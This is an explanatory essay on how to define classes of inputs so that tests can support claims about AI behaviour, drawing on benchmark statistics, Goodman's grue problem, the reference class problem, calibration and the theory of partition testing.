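# Dividing inputs into classes that can support claims about AI behavior

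## What does a claim about a class of inputs say?

An input class is a set of inputs to an AI system that share some description. A behavior claim is a statement that the system does, or doesn't do, a certain thing on that class. Two examples are "The assistant refuses requests for help with making nerve gas" and "The car brakes for pedestrians in daylight." An input is everything the system receives before it acts. For a camera system, that is an image. For a chatbot, it is the prompt (the text a user sends), the earlier conversation, any attached files and whatever comes back from tools such as a web search. Developers and regulators routinely rely on these claims, but the people who make them have nearly always tested the system on only a tiny part of the class.

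### How many prompts there are

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Recent vocabularies mostly hold between 128,000 and 262,000 tokens, judging by a table in *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026). The vocabulary described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 201,088.

Take a prompt of 20 tokens, which is about fifteen words of English. Each position can hold any token in the vocabulary, so the number of possible prompts is

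$$201{,}088^{20} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{106}.$$

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) do the same calculation for the text a model writes, using a smaller vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and get about 9.5 × 10^93.

Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, though an attacker can send gibberish too. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10^20 sensible prompts, and a machine that tried a billion per second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. If just one in a billion of those prompts asked for something harmful, there would be a hundred billion harmful requests of this length alone, and real inputs often run to thousands of tokens.

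A benchmark is a fixed collection of test items with a rule for scoring the responses. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) pooled three published benchmarks of harmful requests, added 30 handwritten requests and removed near-duplicates, which left 875. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight widely used test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 items.

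More testing won't close a gap of that size. To draw any conclusion about the other hundred billion requests from a result on 875, somebody has to state which requests it covers and give a reason to expect the same result on the untested ones.

### The four parts of a behavior claim

A complete claim about AI behavior specifies the system, the class of inputs, the behavior and how it is scored, and the strength of the claim. Most everyday claims lack at least one of these.

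Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, shows how a benchmark score on "legal tasks" can seem to apply to a law firm's work because the two share that label. Reynolds compares the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period on each side. For the benchmark, the object is one build of a model, the cases are questions generated from templates, and the outcome is a correct answer. For the firm, the object is that model plus a legal database, a set of prompts and a lawyer who reviews the draft. The cases are research requests from the firm's log, and the outcome is a defect that remains in the final memo. None of the five match. The four-part form used here puts Reynolds's conditions and period under the system, and adds strength as a separate part.

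**The system.** A product like a chatbot combines a model with other components. Hydari and Iqbal list the instructions, memory, tools and guardrails, and a change to any of these can change how the product behaves. The instructions include the system prompt, which is text the developer places before the user's message. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually samples the next token at random from those probabilities, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, warns in its *Best Practice* (2026) that outputs still vary at "temperature zero", the setting meant to remove the randomness, for instance because of how a provider batches requests together. It advises outside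 evaluators to record the sampling settings, the company serving the model, and whether the safeguards were on or off.

The input class "requests for X" is less definite than it sounds. It is unclear whether the class includes requests in Swahili, requests that a user spreads over six innocent-looking messages, or requests inside a web page the assistant opens. Tests that use only single messages in English don't show how the assistant handles these other cases.

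**The behavior and its scoring.** *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) sorts responses into refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance, so its scoring can capture both answering a harmful request and the opposite failure, refusing a harmless one (over-refusal). Many tests use a cruder rule and pass any response in which a judge, often another AI model, finds nothing harmful. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) points out that passing such a test isn't the same as refusing. A model that misunderstood the question or produced unusable text also passes. Under this rule, a model can look safe in a language because it handles that language badly.

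The unit of counting also matters. Kaur discusses an example from the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four prompts had a response worse than a fixed refusal, a failure rate of about 1.2% per prompt. But users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate the failure rate per response because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad.

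### "The assistant refuses requests for X", in four strengths

The last part is strength, which is how much we claim about the class. Sampling makes the assistant's responses partly random, so let *p(x)* be the probability that it refuses input *x*. The everyday sentence can then mean any of these.

| Strength | What the sentence means | What supports it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | *p(x)* = 1 for every request for X | A proof, or a check of every member and every possible response | One answered request |
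| Bounded failure rate | Among requests for X that arrive in some stated way, the share that get an answer is at most, say, 0.1% | A large enough independent sample with few or no failures | So many failures in such a sample that a rate of 0.1% is no longer plausible |
| Average score | The mean refusal rate on a stated set of requests is, say, 97% | Scored runs on that set | Repeated runs with a clearly different mean |
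| At least one input | *p(x)* > 0 for some request for X | One refusal | A proof that the assistant never refuses |

Most listeners probably hear the every-input version, which testing supports least. A tester who sends each prompt once and sees only refusals hasn't shown that the model will always refuse even those prompts. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) mapped a tree of possible continuations for 100 harmful behaviors across four models and computed the probability of reaching a harmful one. They found that a model can refuse in a sampled output and still have a substantial probability of producing harmful text. A more modest every-input claim would set a floor on the probability of refusal, such as *p(x)* ≥ 0.99 for every request in the class. One answered request wouldn't refute that claim, and a tester would have to run each prompt many times to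 check it.

A bounded failure rate needs two further ideas, a distribution and an independent sample. A distribution specifies how likely each input is to occur. A failure rate of one in a thousand is meaningful only relative to a distribution, such as requests from ordinary users or requests from people trying hard to get X. In an independent sample, each input is drawn from that distribution without affecting the other draws. Ten rewordings of a single request are not ten independent draws, because a model that fails on one will tend to fail on the others.

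*R-BED* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AI systems, has evaluators choose the highest failure rate they can tolerate before they run the test. The claim counts as supported only if the upper confidence bound, roughly the highest failure rate that the results leave plausible, is at or below that limit. If there are no failures, 29 trials are enough for a limit of 10%, but a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. If the bound is above the limit, the claim is "unresolved", which *R-BED* keeps separate from both "refuted" and "safe". I think this category is the most useful part of the framework, because people so often mistake a short test with no failures for evidence of safety.

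An average score is the easiest of the four to produce. When each response is counted as a refusal or not, the average is one minus the failure rate, and it sets no upper limit on that rate. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes two readings of an average score. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed questions in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is performance across the wider population of similar questions, and it is more uncertain because the benchmark's makers could have picked other questions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes a stricter view, that benchmarks typically support at most descriptive claims, which cover only what happened in this sample under these conditions. The disagreement is about whether the benchmark questions resemble a random draw from the population.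 Kaur notes that benchmark makers often generate prompts from a modest number of templates, which supports the stricter view.

Averages also hide inputs in the class on which the model behaves badly. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, ran GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, many times on each of 100 harmful prompts. It refused most of them more than 95% of the time, but the researchers estimated a 90% probability that it refused at least one prompt less than 2% of the time. Anyone who found that prompt would get an answer on almost every attempt, even though the prompt would barely lower the average refusal rate.

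Read literally, the at-least-one version is worthless as reassurance, because it means only that the assistant once refused somebody. The claim that at least one request for X gets an answer matters a great deal, because it is the negation of the every-input claim. People establish it with a jailbreak, an input crafted to get around a model's safeguards, and one reproducible jailbreak is enough. Failed attempts, however many there are, are very weak evidence against it, because a rare weakness would produce the same run of failures. Claims that a model *can* do something also have this at-least-one form.

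### Five ways to state the class

A tester can define the class with a **list** of inputs. Membership is then trivial to check, but a claim about the class strictly covers only the listed inputs. If the list is public, its contents can also leak into a model's training data, and the model may then do better on them than on new inputs.

A **rule** covers more cases, because it generates or admits ones that nobody has seen yet. Reynolds insists on a rule for this reason, using the example of an employment-law group in Ontario that wants to use an AI research tool. An eligible request is in English, concerns Ontario law, supplies the relevant dates and facts, and asks either whether a termination clause is enforceable or how much notice is reasonable. Requests that raise a novel constitutional issue are excluded. Software can check the language of a request, but recognizing a novel constitutional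 issue takes a lawyer, so even a careful rule can have clauses that depend on judgment.

A class can be defined by **distance**, meaning that it contains everything close enough to a given input. For example, it might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by no more than a set amount at each pixel. Whether an image belongs to that class can be calculated. Text has no equally obvious measure of distance. To remove duplicates, *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* turned each request into a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning and treated two requests as the same if their similarity was above 0.85. This test is precise, but a different way of producing the numbers would put the boundary somewhere else.

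A **probability distribution** gives each input a weight instead of a yes or no. A company can draw from one by sampling its chat logs, but it can't tell which distribution a single prompt came from, so it has to compare whole samples. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 messages from real users and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. This difference is expected because the benchmarks imitate attackers, and Kaur notes that the result leaves open how close they come to real attacks.

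Most claims that matter to the public use a **description in words**, such as "requests for X", so somebody has to judge whether each case fits. Of the 875 pooled requests, 494 kept the category labels of their original benchmarks and an AI model sorted the other 381. Nine of the 875 fitted no category. All the pooled requests were meant to be harmful by their writers. A question about pesticide chemistry from an anonymous user is much harder to classify, and two sensible judges may well disagree about it. There is a rough trade-off between lists and distances, which make membership easy to check but seldom match what people are worried about, and verbal descriptions, which match those concerns but leave the boundary open to argument.

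Researchers and engineers have built several more specialized kinds of class from these ideas. A robustness neighborhood contains all inputs within a stated distance of one input, and mathematicians can sometimes prove a claim about every member. Other researchers group prompts that mean the same thing to a person and check whether the model responds to them alike. Makers of driverless cars specify an operating domain, the road, weather and light conditions in which the car is meant to work. Statisticians classify the ways inputs in use can drift from inputs in testing, and companies sample records of past use in the hope that future use will resemble it. Evaluators of dangerous abilities sort tasks into capability categories such as hacking or biology. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, usually has to rely on several of these classes.

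## When do tests on some members support a conclusion about the rest?

Test results alone don't show that untested cases will turn out the same way. Philosophers call the step from observed cases to unobserved ones induction. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we can't prove from experience that the future will resemble the past, because any such proof would already assume it. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman added that even if the future does resemble the past, it will also differ from it in countless ways, and we can't tell from our observations which resemblances will last.

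Goodman pointed out that if one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is some reason to think other pieces will, but if one man in a room is a third son, that is no reason to think the other men are. A description is *projectible* when its observed instances support conclusions about unobserved ones. Goodman used an invented color word to argue that the observations can't account for why some descriptions are projectible and others aren't.

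### The grue argument

1. Everyone who has examined an emerald so far has found it green.
2. Call a thing *grue* if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue.
3. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is therefore grue as well as green.
4. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit exactly the same observations, and neither has a counterexample.
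5. The two hypotheses disagree about an emerald that a miner first digs up in 2031. If all emeralds are green, it will be green. If all emeralds are grue, it will be blue.

A rule of induction that only counts favorable cases must support both predictions equally. With a different invented word, the same emeralds would support a prediction of red emeralds.

The hypotheses differ only about emeralds that nobody examines before 2030. No stone has to change color at the deadline, though readers sometimes take the argument that way. An emerald in a museum today is both green and grue, and it will still be both in 2031.

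Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. He introduced a partner word, *bleen*, which swaps the two colors. If we start with "grue" and "bleen" as our basic words, we need a date to define "green" too.

| | Someone examines it before 2030 | Nobody examines it before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Green thing | grue | bleen |
| Blue thing | bleen | grue |

Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" odd, because they would define a green thing as one that is grue if someone examines it before 2030 and bleen otherwise. Whether a word needs a date in its definition therefore depends on which words we start from.

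We also can't reject every description that treats cases differently on either side of a boundary, because some of them are right. People who live by the sea could boil a million kettles and find that the water always boils at about 100 °C. Their results fit both "water boils at 100 °C" and "water boils at 100 °C near sea level and at lower temperatures in the mountains". The second description is correct, since water boils at roughly 88 °C in La Paz, about 3,600 meters up, but it might sound as contrived as grue to anyone who had never left the coast.

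### Entrenchment and its critics

Goodman's own solution was to look at how people have used the words. A description is *entrenched* to the extent that people have relied on it to draw conclusions about unexamined cases from examined ones. People have long used "green" this way, but not "grue". When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict over new cases, Goodman rejects the one whose terms are much less entrenched. Entrenchment belongs to the class of things a word picks out, so French speakers who make predictions with *vert* also help to entrench "green".

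Judging terms by their past use seems hard on new scientific terms, which have no record. Goodman accepted a new term if it didn't conflict with a better-entrenched one, and he also let general hypotheses support narrower ones. For example, suppose you have emptied many bags of marbles from one stack, and each bag held a single color, some all red and others all blue. You draw one marble from a new bag and it is yellow. You can be fairly confident that the whole bag is yellow, because every earlier bag from the stack held only one color.

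Critics find the central idea hard to accept because it makes good inference depend on the history of language. If our ancestors had made their predictions with "grue", the rule would now favor "grue" given the same emeralds. Goodman largely accepted this. He held that we justify rules of inference by fitting them to the inferences we accept, and correct those inferences in light of the rules, and that neither has any further justification. But this doesn't explain why predictions made with entrenched words succeed, and some of them fail. The coastal people's hypothesis about boiling water is extremely well entrenched, yet it fails in La Paz.

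In *Grue* (1975), Frank Jackson looked instead at how the observed cases came to have their property. A diner who has seen only red lobsters, and who knows that cooking turned them red, shouldn't conclude that lobsters in the sea are red. Jackson's condition is roughly that the observed things would have had the property even if nobody had observed them. "Green" meets this condition, because an emerald now in a museum would still have been green if miners had left it in the ground past 2030. "Grue" does not meet it, because the same emerald left in the ground would not have been grue.

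A believer in grue could insist that the buried emerald would have stayed grue and therefore been blue. To answer that, we need to know something about what gives emeralds their color, which we can't learn from counting examined stones or from the history of our words.

### Why some groupings work

W. V. Quine's *Natural Kinds* (1969) links projectible descriptions to kinds, and kinds to similarity. We expect an unexamined emerald to be green because it strikes us as similar to other emeralds and we class it with them. In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine suggests that this sense of similarity, insofar as it fits the regularities of nature, is presumably a product of natural selection. Animals that grouped poisonous berries with edible ones left fewer descendants. Science later replaces the inborn sense with standards drawn from theory. A marsupial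 mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than a kangaroo, but zoology classes it as a closer relative of the kangaroo.

For Quine, a grouping supports induction because natural selection and then science have eliminated worse ones. How reliable an inherited sense of similarity is depends on how well it fits present conditions, so we have much less reason to trust it outside the conditions that shaped it.

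Kinds that support science in this way are often called natural kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines them as groupings that reflect the structure of the natural world rather than human interests and actions. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, traces their link with induction to a worry in John Locke. When every sample of a substance so far has shown a certain power because of its microscopic structure, we have reason to expect that power in other samples only if we have reason to think they share the structure. We have no such reason if we sort substances merely as it suits us.

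Boyd proposes that many kinds are *homeostatic property clusters*. Such a kind consists of properties that often occur together and the mechanisms that keep them together. Biological species are the main example. Members of a species share features of body and behavior, but an individual can lack some of these features and still belong. In species that reproduce sexually, interbreeding helps keep the features together. A population that is becoming a new species may be neither clearly inside the original species nor clearly outside it. Boyd thinks it would be a mistake to draw a sharp line there, because evolution depends on such intermediate cases.

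If Boyd is right, a good class usually supports conclusions about most of its members but seldom about all of them. Most ravens are black, for example, but a few are white. To find where a generalization will fail, we should look for where the mechanism that produces the shared property stops working.

Boyd also explains why we don't need an experiment to refute grue. Evidence substantially supports a theory only if it counts against the theory's plausible rivals and the experiment controls for the distortions that plausible theories suggest. A rival is plausible if it fits well with our best-confirmed background theories. Nothing we know about minerals connects an emerald's color with when someone first looks at it, so grue isn't a plausible rival. The mountain hypothesis about water is plausible, because water's boiling point depends on air pressure, which falls with height.

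This makes every judgment of projectibility only as reliable as the theories behind it. Boyd accepts that such judgments are always open to revision, and that we can't justify any principle of induction independently of experience. Hume's problem therefore remains, but Boyd offers an account of how we tell good groupings from bad ones once we already know a fair amount.

The philosopher Ian Hacking objected that people, not nature, hold property clusters together. He added that classifying people changes them, since those who learn how an investigator has labeled them may start to behave differently, and the class then shifts during the study. Boyd replied that in many clusters the unifying mechanism is causal and has nothing to do with our decisions. What counts as a gene depends on facts about the world in a way that what counts as a fish fork doesn't. Boyd granted that labels can have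 a large effect on people but held that the effect works through ordinary causes, which we can study. That seems right, though it means that a generalization about people may need fresh evidence after they hear of it.

### One case, several frequencies

Choosing which description to carry over to new cases is closely related to choosing which group's frequency to use when estimating the probability of a single case. That group is called the *reference class*, and we have to choose one because most cases belong to many groups.

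The logician John Venn gave an example in *The Logic of Chance* (1866, later revised). Suppose that nine in ten English people who move to Madeira are worse off for it, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit from the move. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, so the two rates support opposite conclusions about whether he should go.

The two figures are compatible, but even together we can't use them to work out Smith's chance of benefiting. Suppose each group has 10,000 people, and 100 people belong to both. All of those 100 might benefit, or none might, and the results for the other members could keep both overall rates the same. If we judge Smith's chance by the people who share both features, it could be anything from 0 to 100%.

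Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, state the general condition. The problem arises for a case *e* and an outcome *P* when there are two classes *A* and *B* such that

$$e \in A \cap B,\qquad A \not\subset B,\qquad B \not\subset A,\qquad \Pr(P \mid A) \neq \Pr(P \mid B).$$

Officers at New York's Kennedy airport caught Charles Shonubi, a New Jersey toll collector, with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract. This was possibly one of eight smuggling trips, and the sentencing rules required the court to estimate the total he had carried on all of them. A government statistician based an estimate on Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport between Shonubi's first and last known trips. Shonubi was Nigerian, but he also belonged to the classes of smugglers caught anywhere, smugglers living in New Jersey, and toll collectors.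 Each class would have given a different figure. Toll collectors seem an absurd choice because we see no connection between collecting tolls and the amount of heroin a courier can swallow. We base that judgment on what we know about smuggling, and couldn't have reached it from the court's numbers.

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who identified probability with long-run frequency, proposed in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) that we use the narrowest class for which we can compile reliable statistics. For John Smith, that would be English people with tuberculosis, if there are reliable statistics on them. If there aren't, Reichenbach thought no formula could combine the figures for English people and for people with tuberculosis, and the only option was to collect data on people who belong to both classes.

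Reichenbach's rule is sensible, but narrowing a class usually leaves fewer cases, which makes its frequency less reliable. A frequency near 50% from a random sample of 10,000 cases is accurate to about one percentage point. From 25 cases, it could easily be off by twenty. If we narrow the class until John Smith is its only member, it has no useful frequency. The rule also doesn't specify how much reliability to give up for a closer match, and several classes can tie for narrowest.

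Some ways of narrowing a class matter far more than others. Chang and colleagues retell a story from the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member of a Washington club where most attendants but few members were Black. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. All the attendants wore uniforms, so she could have corrected her guess that he was one by looking at his clothes.

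Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that this problem affects every major interpretation of probability, including those that take probability to measure a physical tendency or a reasonable degree of belief. Philosophers had often treated it as a difficulty for those who, like Reichenbach, define probability by frequencies. According to Hájek, the accounts that escape the problem give no guidance on what to believe. He proposed that we treat probabilities as conditional from the start, so that Smith can have one probability given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, without contradiction. This removes the puzzle over which figure is Smith's "real" probability, but it doesn't settle which one he should act on. Hájek was pessimistic about finding a general theory of which class to use.

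### Calibrated scores have the same problem

Computer programs now assign probabilities to large numbers of individuals, such as the probability that a defendant will commit another crime. A scoring system is *calibrated* if the outcome happens to 80% of the people it scores at 80%, and likewise for every other score. It is calibrated within groups if this also holds within each of a chosen set of groups, such as racial groups. Many writers on fairness conclude that a score then means the same thing whichever group a person belongs to.

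Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that this conclusion assumes an answer to the reference class problem. In Hu's invented example, everyone in the table below has a score of 8, meaning 80%. Each cell shows how often the outcome occurs, and all cells hold the same number of people.

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
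| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Each row averages 80%, so the score is calibrated by race, by age and by the two together. The columns average 92.5% and 67.5%, so it isn't calibrated by sex. Emily is white, 20 and female. Her chance of the outcome is 80% if we consider only her race or only her age, 67.5% if we consider only her sex, and 70% if we consider all three. Under Reichenbach's rule, we would use 70% until we learn something else about her.

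Adding more groups to the list helps, but Hu shows that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group. For example, among people who score 80% but turn out not to have the outcome, the actual rate is zero. Nobody could identify that group in advance, so its miscalibration is a weak objection to a real scoring system. Emily's case is more serious because her sex was on record from the start.

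*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues more hopefully that statistical methods can reduce the problem when a system makes many predictions at once, though they can't settle the right figure for one person. It also concedes that no finite amount of data can confirm that a class has no subdivision with a different frequency. That concession doesn't settle what statistics can guarantee for a large but limited list of subgroups.

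Chang and colleagues propose to reconcile rival predictors instead of choosing between their reference classes. They describe a comparison of three established scores for heart disease, in which the advice for at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin depended on which score the doctor used. Their proposal uses Reconcile, a method that the computer scientist Aaron Roth and colleagues developed in 2022. When two predictors disagree about many people, Reconcile groups the people for whom the first gives a higher figure than the second. The predictors can't both be right on average about that group, so Reconcile uses the recorded outcomes to determine which one to correct. It repeats this, also grouping people for whom the second figure is higher, until the two predictors nearly agree about nearly everyone.

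However, Reconcile can't resolve the grue problem. A predictor built on "green" and one built on "grue" agree about every emerald observed before 2030, so no data from before then can show which to correct. We can construct a rival like "grue" for any run of past agreement, so we can never determine from that agreement alone which class we may extend it to. We need some further reason to expect the untested members to be like the tested ones.

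Tests on some members can support a conclusion about the rest if we choose those members at random. Suppose we draw 20 marbles at random from a bag of 1,000, and all 20 are green. If half the marbles in the bag were blue and the rest green, this would happen less than once in a million tries. The draw is therefore strong evidence that most of the remaining marbles are green, even if we don't know who filled the bag or why. But this reasoning covers only marbles we could have drawn. No one in 2026 can randomly sample the emeralds that miners will dig up in 2031, so we can't draw conclusions about those without knowing what makes an emerald green.

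## Can inputs be divided so that one test per class is enough?

Even a simple program accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so in the 1970s software testers began looking for ways to divide the inputs into classes whose members the program would handle alike. One test from each class would then show how the program handles the rest of that class. Testers call this *partition testing* because the classes form a partition, meaning that every input belongs to exactly one class.

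*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) uses the example of a program that calculates a company's invoices. The company sells product X at £5 and product Y at £10. It takes 5% off an order worth more than £200, or 20% off one worth more than £1,000, and a further 10% off any order for more than thirty Xs. A tester can divide the orders by the specification, which states what the program should do, grouping orders whose prices come from the same formula. There are three bands of order value, each with or without the further 10% discount, so this gives six classes. The tester can also divide the orders by the path the computer follows through the code, and this program has six paths.

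The two divisions nearly match. However, the specification covers only orders for zero or more of each product, and the program doesn't check for negative quantities. An order for minus five Ys therefore follows one of the six paths but belongs to none of the specification's classes.

Suppose the programmer makes a small mistake, so the program also gives the 5% discount on orders of exactly £200. The class of orders for at most thirty Xs that come to £200 or less contains 411 possible orders, and 16 of them come to exactly £200. The program gets those 16 wrong and the other 395 right, so a tester who tries one order at random from this class will miss the mistake about 96% of the time.

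### What one test per class requires

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, asked when a successful test would prove a program correct. They defined two conditions that a rule for choosing sets of test inputs could meet. A rule is *reliable* if the program passes either every set the rule allows or none of them. A rule is *valid* if, whenever the program handles some input wrongly, at least one allowed set would reveal an error. If a rule meets both conditions, passing a single allowed set proves the program correct, because any error would make the program fail some allowed set, and therefore all of them.

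A rule can easily meet one condition without the other. For the faulty invoice program, the rule "try any one order" is valid, because the tester might pick an order of exactly £200, but it isn't reliable. The rule "try only the empty order" is reliable, because the program always gets that order right, but it isn't valid. Zhu and colleagues credit Weyuker and Ostrand's *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (1980) with showing that every rule meets at least one of the conditions for any given program. If a rule isn't valid, all the sets it allows miss the error, so they all pass and the rule is reliable. But Howden showed in 1976 that no computable rule meets both conditions in general.

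Weyuker and Ostrand shifted attention from the whole set of tests to the separate classes. They wanted *revealing* classes, in which one failure means that every member fails. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call such a class *homogeneous*. The program handles either all of its members correctly or all of them incorrectly, so one test is enough.

Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, points out that homogeneity is an assumption about the program and its specification that the tester has to make before testing. Without such an assumption, a finite number of results can't support a conclusion about infinitely many inputs. Bougé therefore separates proving that the chosen tests are sufficient from running them.

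The definition also assumes that the same input always produces the same output, which *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2014) states explicitly. A chatbot's responses are partly random, so even a single prompt can form a mixed class, with some runs passing and others failing. We can avoid this by defining a pass as a high enough refusal rate, but then each test requires many runs.

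### Hamlet and Taylor's theorem

Hamlet and Taylor asked what perfect classes would look like. Their example is a program that reads the sides of a triangle as three whole numbers and prints "scalene", "isosceles" or "equilateral". They divide the triangles by the answer the specification requires, and again by the answer the program gives, with an extra class for triangles on which it gives no answer. Then they intersect the two divisions. The table shows the result for a program that calls some isosceles triangles equilateral and gives no answer for some scalene ones.

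| Required answer | Program prints "scalene" | Program prints "isosceles" | Program prints "equilateral" | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalene | correct | empty | empty | **wrong** |
| Isosceles | empty | correct | **wrong** | empty |
| Equilateral | empty | empty | correct | empty |

Every cell is homogeneous, because all its inputs have the same required answer and the program gives them all the same actual answer. The theorem is that if a tester tries one input from every nonempty cell, the program passes all the tests exactly when it is correct.

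To see why, write *P(x)* for the program's answer to input *x* and *S(x)* for the required answer. Suppose the program passes every test. Any input *x* shares a cell with some input *t* that the tester tried, so

$$P(x) = P(t) = S(t) = S(x).$$

The outer equalities hold because *x* and *t* are in the same column and the same row, and the middle one holds because the program passed on *t*.

But the tester can't carry out this procedure, and Hamlet and Taylor call the partition "in principle perfect but perfectly useless for testing". To try one input from each occupied cell, the tester must know which cells are occupied. Someone who enters the sides 5, 5 and 5 and gets "equilateral" learns that the bottom "correct" cell has a member, but not whether the program also calls some isosceles triangle equilateral, perhaps one with sides of 700, 700 and 701. Anyone who knows that all the cells for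 wrong answers are empty already has a proof that the program is correct and doesn't need the tests.

If testers know the classes are perfect in this sense, the program's correctness follows without testing. But if a class may be mixed, one test isn't enough, and they have to sample its members much as they would if the inputs hadn't been divided. Narrowing the other classes doesn't help as long as one large mixed class remains.

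A partial proof can make a few tests enough for a whole class. Zhu and colleagues describe this for the invoice program. Suppose an engineer reads the code and proves that, for every order in the class of 411, the program multiplies the number of Xs by one fixed price and the number of Ys by another. Two tests are then enough. If the program charges £5 for a single X and £10 for a single Y, it is right about all 411 orders. The engineer has proved only the form of the calculation, so the tests are still needed to check the prices. If the program had the mistake at £200, it would use a different formula for 16 of the orders and the two tests would not be enough, but the engineer should find that while reading the code.

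The blog post *Proofs from Tests* sketches a research project to extend this approach and describes the trade-off in choosing the classes. Narrow classes make the proof easier because each one covers less behavior, but they require more tests.

### Is sampling each class better than sampling at random?

Most testers have to make do with imperfect classes. In 1984, Duran and Ntafos used simulation to compare running some tests in every class with running the same number on inputs chosen at random from the whole set. They found surprisingly little difference in how many faults the two methods caught.

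Hamlet and Taylor repeated one of Duran and Ntafos's cases, which had 25 classes and one test in each. Every class had a 2% chance of consisting almost entirely of failing inputs, and otherwise had a failure rate below 5%. Partition testing found at least one failure in 75% of the trials, and 25 random tests did so in 66%. Duran and Ntafos had calculated that 32 random tests would do as well as the 25 partition tests, so random testing could easily take less work if drawing up the classes took any effort.

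Hamlet and Taylor then varied the simulation to find out what makes a partition useful. Making the classes more homogeneous helped only slightly. Partition testing gained more when a random test would seldom hit the classes with high failure rates. In one such setting, partition testing found a failure 71% of the time, compared with 48% for random testing.

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, worked out the mathematics behind these results. Suppose class *i* has a failure rate of θ*ᵢ* and receives *nᵢ* of the *n* tests, and the tester chooses at random within each class. If θ is the failure rate over all inputs, the chances of finding at least one failure are

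$$P_{\text{partition}} = 1-\prod_i (1-\theta_i)^{n_i}, \qquad P_{\text{random}} = 1-(1-\theta)^n.$$

Suppose 100 inputs, five of which fail, are divided into a class of 80 and a class of 20, and the tester can run ten tests. The table shows the chance of finding a failure.

| Where the five failing inputs are | Ten tests at random | Five in each class | Eight in the large class, two in the small |
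|---|---|---|---|
| All in the small class | 40.1% | 76.3% | 43.8% |
| All in the large class | 40.1% | 27.6% | 40.3% |
| Four in the large class, one in the small | 40.1% | 40.1% | 40.1% |

Five tests in each class is an excellent plan if the failures are in the small class and a poor one if they are in the large class. The eight-and-two split gives each class a share of the tests that matches its share of the inputs. It gains much less in the good case, but it never does worse than random testing. Chen and Yu (1994), in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, extended Weyuker and Jeng's analysis and proved that this holds for any such proportional split. The proof relies on the fact that a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean. If class *i* contains *dᵢ* of the *d* inputs, then

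$$\prod_i (1-\theta_i)^{d_i/d} \;\le\; \sum_i \frac{d_i}{d}(1-\theta_i) = 1-\theta.$$

Raising both sides to the power *n* gives the chance that every test misses, under the proportional split on the left and under random testing on the right.

*Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) reports a later proof that no other way of allocating the tests has this guarantee. If a class gets less than its share, all the failing inputs might be in that class.

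Tests often can't be allocated in exact proportion to class size. *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing* (Chan, Chen and Tse, 1997) gives the example of ten tests for classes of 64 and 36 inputs, which would require 6.4 tests in one class and 3.6 in the other. Very small classes are a worse problem, since a class with a millionth of the inputs would get almost no tests. Ntafos objected in 1998 that exact proportional allocation can require an enormous number of tests, and that it makes the stronger method work like the weaker one. Chen and colleagues replied that they had never called proportional allocation the best method, only a safe one for testers who know nothing about where the failures are. When exact proportions are impossible, they suggest giving every class one test and then assigning each further test to the class with the lowest sampling rate.

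One test per class can also be useful when the classes are not homogeneous. If a tester divides the inputs into equal-sized classes and runs one test in each, the tests are split in proportion to class size. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on published programs with planted errors, in which this method improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average. Spreading the tests out helps because failing inputs often lie close together, as the 16 orders of exactly £200 do on a graph of Xs against Ys.

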